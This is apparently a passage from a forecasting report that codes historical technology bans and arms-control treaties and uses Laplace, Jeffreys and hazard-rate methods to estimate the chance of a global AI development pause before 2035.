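| Case | Proposed / in force | Leading developers bound at the start | Law or custom | Verification | Valuable / fast-moving | Held for ten years, and how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 1974 / 1974 | Yes, by consent | Custom | None | Not yet / yes | No; replaced by safety rules in 1975–76 |
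| Montreal Protocol | 1983 / 1989 | Yes | Treaty | National reports and air measurements | Yes / no | Yes; still in force |
| Commercial whaling moratorium | 1972 / 1986 | No; Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected | Treaty with a right to opt out | Mostly national reports | Some / no | No; Norway resumed in 1993, though the moratorium remains |
| High-seas driftnet moratorium | 1989 / 1992 | Yes, in practice | UN resolution, backed by national laws | Patrols | Some / no | Yes; still in place |
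| Human cloning | 2001 / never, as a global treaty | Mostly, by national rules | UN declaration and national laws | None internationally | Little / yes | Treaty never in force; national bans have held |
| Heritable genome editing | 2015 / never, as a global moratorium | Partly, by national rules | Custom and national laws | None internationally | Little / yes | Global moratorium never in force; American clause renewed yearly |
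| Gain-of-function funding pause | 2014 / 2014 | Partly; only work with American federal money | Funding rule | Checks by funders | Some / yes | No; lifted in 2017, stricter rule in 2026 |
| Ocean fertilisation and geoengineering | 2008 / 2008, widened in 2010 | Partly; the United States is outside the convention | Non-binding decisions | None | Possibly / no | Yes, with at least one breach |
| Mirror life | 2024 / 2024, informally | Apparently, by consent | Custom; American funding rule since 2026 | None | Little / yes | Too early to say |

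## Why some bans were agreed and held while others failed

Eight of the 21 attempts coded so far bound the leading developers, in law or in practice, for at least ten years: the partial test ban, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the blinding laser protocol, the Montreal Protocol and the driftnet moratorium. Stricter coding would exclude a few of these, since the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban from the start and the driftnet resolutions have no legal force. Twelve others did not meet this standard, and the remaining one, on mirror life, is too recent to judge. The ten-year requirement is much stricter than what a global AI pause has to meet.

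Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban's success depends on how much states want it and how practical it is. States want a ban more when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A ban is practical when few states have to agree, when they know exactly what it forbids, and when they can obey it and check on each other. These factors draw on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both rank a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. All four derived their factors from past bans, so those bans can't independently test them.

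### What a ban takes away

Governments should find it easier to give up a technology that isn't much use to them. Scharre and Lamberth's best example compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as powerful. Poison gas has some value, since it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that spoil their aim and make it hard to breathe, but most states have been willing to do without it.

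Yet attempts to ban clearly valuable technologies succeeded about as often as other attempts. Of the 20 attempts old enough to judge, eight concerned a technology that was clearly valuable when the ban was proposed. Three of those eight (38%) succeeded: the partial test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. Five of the other 12 (42%) succeeded, which is no real difference in such a small sample.

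How much parties had to give up explains the results better than how valuable the technology was. The partial test ban let the superpowers continue testing underground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences but let each side keep its offensive missiles, which it valued more. Under the Montreal Protocol, companies could sell other refrigerants. By contrast, the cloning treaty failed over stem-cell research, even though hardly anyone wanted cloned babies.

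Substitutes make bans easier to comply with, as dazzling lasers did for the laser protocol and missiles did for the ban on bombs in orbit. The Montreal Protocol phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. But forecasters may be wrong to wait for a substitute before expecting a ban, because DuPont neglected its search for alternatives to these substances until regulation looked likely. Substitutes also don't guarantee agreement. The United States uses landmines that deactivate themselves, which greatly reduces the danger to civilians after a war, but it hasn't joined the landmine treaty.

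Restraint on civilian technologies depends partly on who would benefit from them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three cases that AI Impacts investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. Some countries forgo nuclear power and lose tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives as a result, and challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But most of these benefits would have gone to the public, while regulators made many of the decisions. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

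Korzekwa also thinks social norms play a large role, especially when enforceable rules back them. A drug company that infected volunteers in violation of medical ethics might not have survived. Scientists are especially influential early on. Few studied geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years.

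Restraining a technology can also make further restraint easier. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs directly and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Nuclear power became less competitive, which made it easier to do without.

These lessons are plausible, but AI Impacts has no matching cases where people gave in to temptation, and Korzekwa admits to somewhat overstating his confidence. Norms also differ between countries. Italy banned nuclear power while France built a great deal of it, so a norm strong enough to stop a technology in one country may have no effect in a rival country.

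### Few actors and a clear line

Each additional state that a ban needs can refuse, cheat or give the others a reason to leave. All eight successes depended on a handful of states. Two superpowers mattered most for the weapons treaties, three fishing fleets for the driftnet moratorium, and a few large producers for the phase-out of CFCs.

Several bans that failed also depended on few parties. The Baruch Plan needed the consent of only one more state that could build a bomb soon, and the whaling moratorium left just three countries unbound. Having few essential parties looks close to necessary for a ban to succeed, but it is far from sufficient.

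The number of countries a ban needs to cover can also grow after it takes effect. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 2007 Russia was complaining that the treaty did not restrict China, and American strategists had similar worries. Russia later tested forbidden missiles, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also ended because of countries that had never signed it.

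Scharre and Lamberth think a simple, complete ban, such as "no gas", works better than a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances, because each side knows what the other expects and violations are obvious. Limits on how states could use submarines and bombers, for example, collapsed in wartime. The 1980 convention's rules on where armies could lay mines worked so poorly that by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

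Clarity may not be the only reason complete bans have held, because many also forbid states to produce or stockpile the weapon. An army that has no gas can't use it in battle, however vague the ban. Complicated rules have also worked, as in the detailed Soviet–American missile treaties, though these had only two parties and applied in peacetime. The treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has a long list of exceptions in its definitions, although it looks like a simple ban. Australia made sure that it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges.

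Defining a ban by precise technical details is especially risky when the technology is new. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth suggest defining such bans by a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does by covering lasers designed to blind permanently. This avoids that kind of loophole but leaves more room for dispute about which weapons are covered.

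### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states don't agree to limit arms when an agreement could give them the same balance of power without the expense of an arms race. Inspectors with enough access could catch cheating, so the usual explanation, that states fear cheating, also has to account for why they refuse to let inspectors in.

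In their model, State A fears that State B will build a new weapon, and the two states bargain repeatedly over whatever they dispute.

1. A either acts against B, for example by attacking or by building up its own forces, or offers B a peaceful settlement.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
3. If B accepts, it can still invest in the weapon secretly. This costs *k*, and the weapon is ready by the next round with probability *λ*.
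4. At the start of the next round, A learns of any cheating with probability *τ*. Spies and satellites provide some chance of detection, and inspectors raise it.

B will keep its promise only if cheating doesn't pay, which requires:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the two states' combined gain from a deal, compared with its breakdown, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. *δ* is slightly below 1 because both states care a little less about the future than the present. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses the reward if its attempt to get the weapon succeeds, because A then learns of the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating, minus the cost.

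Monitoring has to be much closer when a cheater could succeed quickly. Suppose that *S* is 3, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.95 (all invented numbers). If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each round, A needs an 18% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, A needs a 50% chance of detection, and at 30% it needs 90%.

If spies and satellites are good enough, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If not, B has to let inspectors in, and they may learn more than whether B is cheating. They might find out where its forces are weak or how to hit them. Past a certain point, A would do better to use that information against B than to keep the deal. So there is a minimum level of detection that satisfies A and a maximum that is safe for B, and a deal is possible only if:

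τ(minimum) ≤ τ(maximum)

If A needs a 50% chance of catching B cheating, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would expose B's defences, they reach no deal, although both would prefer one to an arms race. If inspections didn't expose B's defences, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. A could then monitor B perfectly and be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would save money.

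Coe and Vaynman test the argument with archives, memoirs and other historical evidence from three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the size, number and guns of their largest warships. These ships took years to build in the open, where spies could count them. The same powers could not agree to limit armies and aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material were. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, while the same governments spent freely on other arms.

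Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

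In two Cold War cases, arms talks failed at first, then succeeded after obstacles to verification had eased. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, American officials devised a sensor to be placed at a missile factory's exit, which could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Both sides accepted inspections in 1987.

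The comparisons are persuasive, but other things changed as well. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, and the Soviet missile force grew enormously between 1964 and 1972. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings themselves. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

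The wider record mostly supports the theory. Of the eight successes, only the Chemical Weapons Convention sends foreign inspectors into the leading states' facilities. The others relied on satellites, air samples, patrols or national reports, or had no verification. Inspections are also unusual outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones elsewhere in arms control.

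The Biological Weapons Convention only partly fits the model, in which states don't make a deal unless they can monitor it well enough. The superpowers signed it with almost no means of catching each other cheating. The Soviet Union then cheated on a huge scale, as the model would predict. Governments do sometimes sign agreements they can't check, particularly about weapons they have already decided to give up.

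Three things could make inspections safer. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying, though Iraq's experience explains why states may not trust one. Better sensors could reduce the need for inspectors. Open societies have fewer secrets to lose, so two of them should find it easier to agree than two closed ones. A cruder option, which Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote, would have been for governments in the 1920s to ban all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. That ban would have been easy to check but would have wrecked a valuable industry.

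Detecting a violation also achieves little if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually so anxious to protect an agreement that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this. Russia's forbidden tests came to light in 2012, but the United States did not formally accuse it until 2014 and did not withdraw until 2019. But persistent American complaints about the radar at Krasnoyarsk eventually got it torn down.

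### Who gains from the rule

A powerful state has more reason to push for a rule that protects its lead. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance. The clearest example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that Richard Nixon's administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and an advantage over its rivals when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

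A deal can also fail because it favors the country in the lead. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan largely because the United States would have kept its bombs until the plan's last stage.

Coe and Vaynman reply that the desire for an advantage can't explain failure by itself, because a state that wants to stay ahead should prefer to do so at lower cost through an agreement. Their argument would hold if both sides agreed about who would win the race. In 1946 they did not, because many American officials expected their country's nuclear monopoly to last much longer than the three years it had left. With expectations that far apart, no division of power would have looked fair to both governments.

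Rules that serve nobody's interests tend to be ignored. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined the effects of the World Health Organization's voluntary code for recruiting health workers from abroad. Researchers interviewed people in four rich countries eleven months and four years after the code was adopted, and both times most reported no significant change in policy. The study draws on work by Hoffman and Røttingen, who concluded that agreements with social aims need incentives for the parties, institutions that reward compliance or punish violations, and well-funded groups that keep up the pressure.

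### Penalties and the evidence on treaties

Penalties for outsiders work by making it more expensive to refuse than to join. Three of the eight successes had them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, the United States threatened sanctions over driftnets, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The other five successes, all weapons agreements, had no comparable penalties.

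Weapons bans probably need such penalties less, because a state that uses a forbidden weapon has to worry that its enemy will do the same. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it. By contrast, a country that went on making CFCs would hardly suffer more if its rivals made them too, except by having more competitors. Civilian bans therefore need penalties imposed from outside.

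The best-known statistical evidence on penalties comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as a team member explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

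The studies measured different outcomes, from trade to child labour, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far the result is from zero relative to its uncertainty. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no significant effect on average, and some had harmful effects. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour.

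Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature linked to better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also tended to do better. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study's published protocol, had already set out the comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of members, so the findings did not come simply from searching the data for patterns afterwards.

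The result on enforcement deserves some weight, but it concerns penalties for members who break the rules and is weak evidence about penalties for countries that never join. The result on transparency doesn't refute Coe and Vaynman, because under most human rights and environmental treaties governments report on themselves, which is very different from letting a military rival inspect a missile factory.

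The review has wider limits for anyone forecasting a ban. It left out treaties between only two countries, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty. It covered treaties that governments had concluded and researchers had studied, so it can't show why some negotiations never produce a treaty. Its 53 treaties are about 0.02% of the more than 250,000 that exist, although *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes it as an analysis of all 250,000. Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the review team, acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". Finding that a treaty hasn't worked is very different from finding that it hasn't been studied enough, but the title of the original paper suggests only that treaties haven't worked.

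Cause and effect are also hard to separate. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes an ideal experiment that would compare our world with one where the Non-Proliferation Treaty never existed. Researchers have to compare members with non-members instead, and many members may never have wanted a bomb. The same problem affects the review's finding that treaties seem to have larger effects when measured at signature than when measured at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

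### Visible harm and disasters

Visible harm creates pressure for a ban, but it does not guarantee one and is not always needed. Landmine victims helped campaigners persuade 122 governments to sign a treaty within a few years, and the drowning of dolphins created similar pressure for the driftnet moratorium. But the leading military powers never joined the landmine treaty, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not lead to a ban on nuclear weapons. Governments banned blinding lasers before there were many victims. Crootof thinks that public opinion can influence a ban but is "far from decisive".

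A disaster makes harm visible all at once. The Cuban missile crisis probably helped to secure a nuclear test ban, but Washington had already offered much the same ban several times. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* therefore goes too far in crediting the crisis with the first impetus for true nuclear arms control.

Three of the eight successful bans followed a shock, meaning a single event that alarmed governments or the public. The Cuban missile crisis came before the partial test ban, the gas attack on Halabja before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the discovery of the ozone hole before the Montreal Protocol. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude from these cases that disasters produce bans.

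But four of the 12 attempts that fell short also followed a shock. The bombing of Hiroshima preceded the Baruch Plan, the birth of Dolly the sheep preceded the cloning talks, and the birth of gene-edited twins preceded the 2019 proposal for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. The American pause on gain-of-function funding followed safety lapses at government laboratories. Once the failures are included, the apparent effect of shocks almost disappears. Three of the seven attempts that followed a shock succeeded (43%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%).

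Looking only at the successes can make any condition they share seem decisive. Every success involved few essential actors, but a forecaster could learn nothing from that if every failure did too. A condition is useful for forecasting to the extent that it is more common among the successes than among the failures.

These percentages would change noticeably if a coder treated China's first nuclear test as the shock behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or reclassified one or two other cases, so they don't prove that shocks are useless either.

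The 43% figure also doesn't measure how often disasters lead to bans, because it counts only shocks that were followed by a serious attempt at a ban. The reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima did not lead to an international ban on nuclear power. To estimate the chance of a ban after a disaster, a forecaster would have to start from a list of disasters instead of a list of attempted bans.

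Timing may matter more than the size of the shock. When the missile crisis, Halabja and the ozone hole alarmed governments, diplomats were already negotiating over the problem. The treaties followed about ten months after the first shock, almost five years after the second and 28 months after the third. In the four failed attempts, governments were not in formal talks when the shock came. Leaders can sign an existing draft much sooner than they can write a new one. But seven cases are too few to establish that timing matters more, and governments that were already negotiating were presumably keener on a ban to begin with.

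Other crises, such as the U-2 incident, the Berlin crisis and the invasion of Czechoslovakia, made agreement harder. Shocks like these, which make rivals fear each other, usually don't help a ban, though one that makes them fear the technology may.

Memories of disasters can last for decades. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. These events may have caused the opposition, or they may just be convenient examples for people who would have objected anyway, and Korzekwa can't tell which. The public also doesn't always draw the obvious lesson from a disaster. Many people took Chernobyl as a reason to have no reactors at all, though it was a strong argument for building safer ones.

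### A checklist of conditions

| Condition | What to ask | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low military or commercial value | How much would the leading developers lose by complying? | Moderate for the cost of complying; weak for the technology's overall value |
| Available substitutes | Can they get most of the benefit in another way? | Moderate; strongest for CFCs, but a substitute can defeat a ban's purpose |
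| Few actors | How many states have to agree, now and later? | Moderate; true of all eight successes, but also of several failures |
| Cheap verification | Can rivals detect cheating without exposing other secrets? | Fairly strong; a formal model and several historical comparisons, with biological weapons as an exception |
| Clear line | Would both sides recognise a violation? | Moderate; complete bans often differ from limits on use in other ways |
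| Visible harm | Have people seen the damage, and are talks already under way? | Weak; shocks came before failures almost as often as before successes |
| A leading state that gains | Does the rule help the leader without driving away its rivals? | Weak to moderate; the Baruch Plan shows how an advantage can backfire |
| Penalties for outsiders | Does staying out cost more than joining? | Moderate for civilian products, from two cases; weak for weapons, where only the chemical ban had such penalties |

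## Turning the record into a starting probability

The two case tables contain 20 attempts old enough to judge. How many succeeded depends on what counts as success.

A ban or moratorium took effect in some form in 15 of the 20 cases (75%), which is the most generous way to count successes. The exceptions are the Baruch Plan, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the autonomous weapons talks, the cloning treaty and the moratorium on heritable genome editing. But the 15 include the landmine treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban, which the leading military powers never joined.

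Eight of the 20 cases (40%) bound the leading developers for at least ten years. Lowering that threshold to six months, the minimum for a global AI pause, would add at most one case, the voluntary recombinant DNA moratorium.

The closest precedent for an AI pause would be an agreement that bound rival powers to stop developing a valuable, fast-moving technology. Only five attempts concerned a technology coded in the tables as both valuable and fast-moving: the Baruch Plan, the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the autonomous weapons talks. Only the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty succeeded (one in five, or 20%), and its success is debatable because it stopped development of only some kinds of interceptor.

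Binding the leading developers has to be part of the test for success, not a way of choosing the cases. Six of the seven measures that bound them from the start lasted ten years, but nobody knows in advance whether an AI proposal will bind them. A technology's value and pace can be used to choose cases because they are visible when an attempt begins.

### Small samples and zero successes

If ten attempts have all failed, the simple success rate is 0%, which would mean that the eleventh cannot succeed. Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this in the 18th century, while working on the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after *k* successes in *n* attempts, at:

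(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before any evidence all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *k* successes and *n* − *k* failures, each value of *p* gets a weight proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The weighted average of *p* is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the success rate after adding one extra success and one extra failure to the record.

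The Jeffreys alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds only half of each:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The Jeffreys version gives more initial weight than Laplace's rule to values of *p* near 0 and 1. With 0 successes in 10 attempts, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or 8.3%, and the Jeffreys version gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Neither gives zero, because ten failures are weak evidence that something is impossible. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, ten in a row would fail about 60% of the time.

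Eight of the 20 attempts produced bans that bound the leading developers. The two rules give 41% and 40% for that record, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters a little more for one success in five attempts (29% and 25%) and a lot for none in five (14% and 8%).

An estimate from a small sample also needs a range. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the usual textbook margin of error is unreliable for such samples. For 0 of 10, it gives a margin of zero. One of the methods the paper recommends for small samples builds on the Jeffreys rule. In the paper's table of 95% intervals, 0 of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 21.7%, and 8 of 20 with a rate from 21% to 62%.

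Both rules probably overestimate the probability of events that have never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that Laplace's rule starts at 50% before any evidence. In 1950, the first year after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, it would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within the year.

### From attempts to years

These rates measure whether an attempt ever succeeds. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 28 years, but a global AI pause would have to start within 8.07 years to meet the 2035 deadline.

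Applying Laplace's rule with each year as an attempt doesn't work, because the answer depends on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want the chance of at least one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single attempt and gets 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly attempts and gets 48% from the same evidence.

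A hazard rate avoids the problem. It is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet, and the simplest estimate divides successes by years of attempt:

λ = successes / attempt-years

Two attempts that each stay open for five years contribute ten attempt-years. To turn the rate into a probability, divide a window of *T* years into *m* equal slices. The chance of success in each slice is about λT/m, so the chance of no success in any of them is (1 − λT/m)ᵐ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

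P = 1 − exp(−λT)

For example, 3 successes in 400 attempt-years would give a rate of 0.75% a year. Over 8.07 years, λT is 0.0075 × 8.07 = 0.0605, so *P* is about 6%. Using λT itself as the probability gives nearly the same answer here, but λT can exceed 100% if the rate is high or the window is long.

### Counting the years

The calculation counts each attempt from the year of its first serious proposal until a measure takes effect or governments give up, or until 2026 if neither has happened. It treats the Baruch Plan as over in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its bomb, and the cloning treaty as over in 2005. Three moratoria took effect in the year they were proposed, so they add successes but no years. The 20 attempts total 158 attempt-years.

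Three attempts are unfinished: the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty after 32 years, the autonomous weapons talks after 12 and the proposed moratorium on genome editing after 11. Any of them may still succeed, but a forecaster should include their combined 55 years and count no successes from them. Leaving them out would discard the least successful third of the record and raise the estimated chance of binding the leading developers within 8.07 years from 34% to 47%.

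### The starting probabilities

| What counts as success | Successes | Attempt-years | Rate per year | Chance within 8.07 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measure took effect in any form | 15 of 20 | 158 | 9.5% | 54% | 36–71% |
| It bound the leading developers for ten years | 8 of 20 | 158 | 5.1% | 34% | 18–54% |
| It halted development of a valuable, fast-moving technology and bound rival powers | 1 of 5 | 38 | 2.6% | 19% | 2–63% |

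All three figures assume that a serious attempt is under way on the first day of the window. The intervals use the Jeffreys method for rates and are probably too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent. Six of the 12 weapons attempts concerned nuclear weapons, and the same few governments decided most of them. The record also omits some failed proposals, each of which would add years without a success.

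A cruder method gives almost the same answers without assuming a constant rate. All 20 attempts began more than 8.07 years ago, so a forecaster can count how many succeeded within 8.07 years of starting. Eleven of the 20 (55%) took effect in some form in that time, and six (30%) went on to bind the leading developers for ten years. The partial test ban missed the cutoff by a few months. Of the five attempts involving valuable, fast-moving technologies, one (20%) halted development within 8.07 years.

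Sevilla and Erdil's own formula also allows for not knowing the true rate. With *k* successes in *Y* attempt-years, it is:

P = 1 − (1 + T/Y)^−(k + 1)

The formula adds one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does. This raises the chance of binding the leading developers only from 34% to 36%. But it raises the chance of halting a valuable, fast-moving technology from 19% to 32%, because there the imaginary success doubles the number of successes. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is too aggressive when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

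Applying the formula directly to AI can go badly wrong, because the result depends heavily on the chosen start date. There has been no global AI pause in the 3.7 years since the open letter of March 2023, so the formula gives a 69% chance of one before 2035. Counting instead from 1956, when AI researchers held the field's founding workshop, gives 10%.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests setting the chance for the first year from comparable cases instead of accepting 50%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 38, the rate for valuable, fast-moving technologies, the estimate counted from 2023 falls from 69% to about 17%. That estimate comes mostly from the past bans, and the few years without an AI pause hardly affect it.

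### Recoding the disputed cases

With only five cases and one success, a single judgment can move the estimate a long way.

| Change in coding | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bans that bound the leading developers* | | |
| The biological weapons and laser bans fail because they had no verification | 34% | 26% |
| The recombinant DNA moratorium succeeds, although it was voluntary | 34% | 37% |
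| *Halts on a valuable, fast-moving technology* | | |
| The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fails because it left some development legal | 19% | 10% |
| Biological weapons count as valuable, which adds one success | 19% | 31% |
| Nuclear testing in 1994 counts as fast-moving, which adds the comprehensive test ban | 19% | 11% |
| The Baruch Plan's clock runs until 2026 | 19% | 7% |

If the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is counted as a failure, no successes remain and the simple rate is zero. The 10% comes from adding half an imaginary success, as the Jeffreys rule does. Adding a full one, as Sevilla and Erdil do, would give 18%.

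The judgment about verification matters because a global AI pause needs monitoring or penalties, and many agreements have neither. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight.

The starting probability depends most on how many years a forecaster counts for the Baruch Plan. The forecaster could reasonably stop counting in 1949, because the diplomacy was hopeless by then, or count to the present, because the United States and Russia have gone 80 years without agreeing to stop developing nuclear weapons. The choice depends on whether the forecaster thinks a failed attempt to halt AI would soon end or would continue for decades.

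Adding cases would help more than coding these ones more finely. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* compiles a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with the dates they were signed and took effect. A forecaster could code these agreements for value, pace and leading developers, then repeat the calculation on a much larger sample.

### Why a constant rate is doubtful

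The formula assumes that an attempt has the same chance of success every year, but agreements come in bursts. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many specialists regard 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era". Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. If each of the 17 had been equally likely to fall in the 1990s or the 2000s, the chance of all of them falling in the 1990s would have been about 1 in 131,000. This figure overstates the evidence because agreements often come in linked groups, but the rate clearly changed.

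The case tables show the same break, since none of the eight bans that bound the leading developers took effect after 1998. Governments and campaigners have since spent 61 attempt-years without another success, though nearly half of those years went to the comprehensive test ban. At the average rate for the whole record, about three successes would be expected in that time, and the chance of none would be about 5%. Using only the years since 1998, and adding half a success, lowers the estimated chance of binding the leading developers from 34% to 6%.

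Attempts also tend to cluster after shocks, so the years of attempt are not a random sample of years. The average rate is therefore too high for ordinary times and too low for the rare periods when governments are ready to agree. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate is 1% in an ordinary year and 15% in a favourable one. The chance of success over the 8.07 years is then 8% if every year is ordinary and 30% if two are favourable. A forecaster who believes this should focus mostly on whether a favourable period is likely before 2035.

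For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, studied ten arms control treaties in detail, and concluded that the great majority of successful treaties responded to a disaster or an imminent threat of one. But Bennett chose the ten partly for their wide membership and good compliance, and the link between disaster and success nearly disappears in the case tables, which include failures.

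Bennett's finding about preparation seems more useful. In most cases, officials and experts had worked on definitions and verification for years or decades before formal negotiations began, while they waited for the politics to change. The chance of success in a given year therefore depends partly on how much of this work already exists. MIRI and others have drafted treaties for AI, but no government has proposed one.

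### How long bans take

The 15 measures that took effect did so a median of four years after the first serious proposal. That includes three moratoria that began almost immediately and didn't need a treaty. The 11 measures that rested on a treaty took a median of six years, with a range of three to 28 years. Fewer than half of all 20 attempts ever bound the leading developers, so there is no median delay for reaching that point.

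Most of the delay comes before signature. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) gives dates for eight weapons treaties that opened for signature between 1925 and 1977 and later took effect. The median wait from signature to entry into force was about a year and a half. The partial test ban took only 66 days, and the Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years.

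Formal talks on halting frontier AI have not begun. If a treaty took the median six years, talks would have to begin by the start of 2029 for it to be in force before 2035. Even the fastest treaties in the tables, on landmines and missile defence, took between two and three years, so talks that opened after 2032 would have to move faster than any of them. Matching national orders could take effect much sooner, and they would count as a pause under the working definition. The American government paused gain-of-function funding with a single announcement, though it did not have to persuade a rival to do the same.

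A late start lowers the probability even if the yearly rate stays the same. For a halt on a valuable, fast-moving technology, the chance is 19% if a serious attempt begins now, 15% if it begins at the start of 2029 and 10% if it begins at the start of 2031. If an attempt is certain to begin before 2035 and every start date is equally likely, the average is also about 10%. That is slightly too high, because the formula gives some chance of success even to talks that open in 2034.

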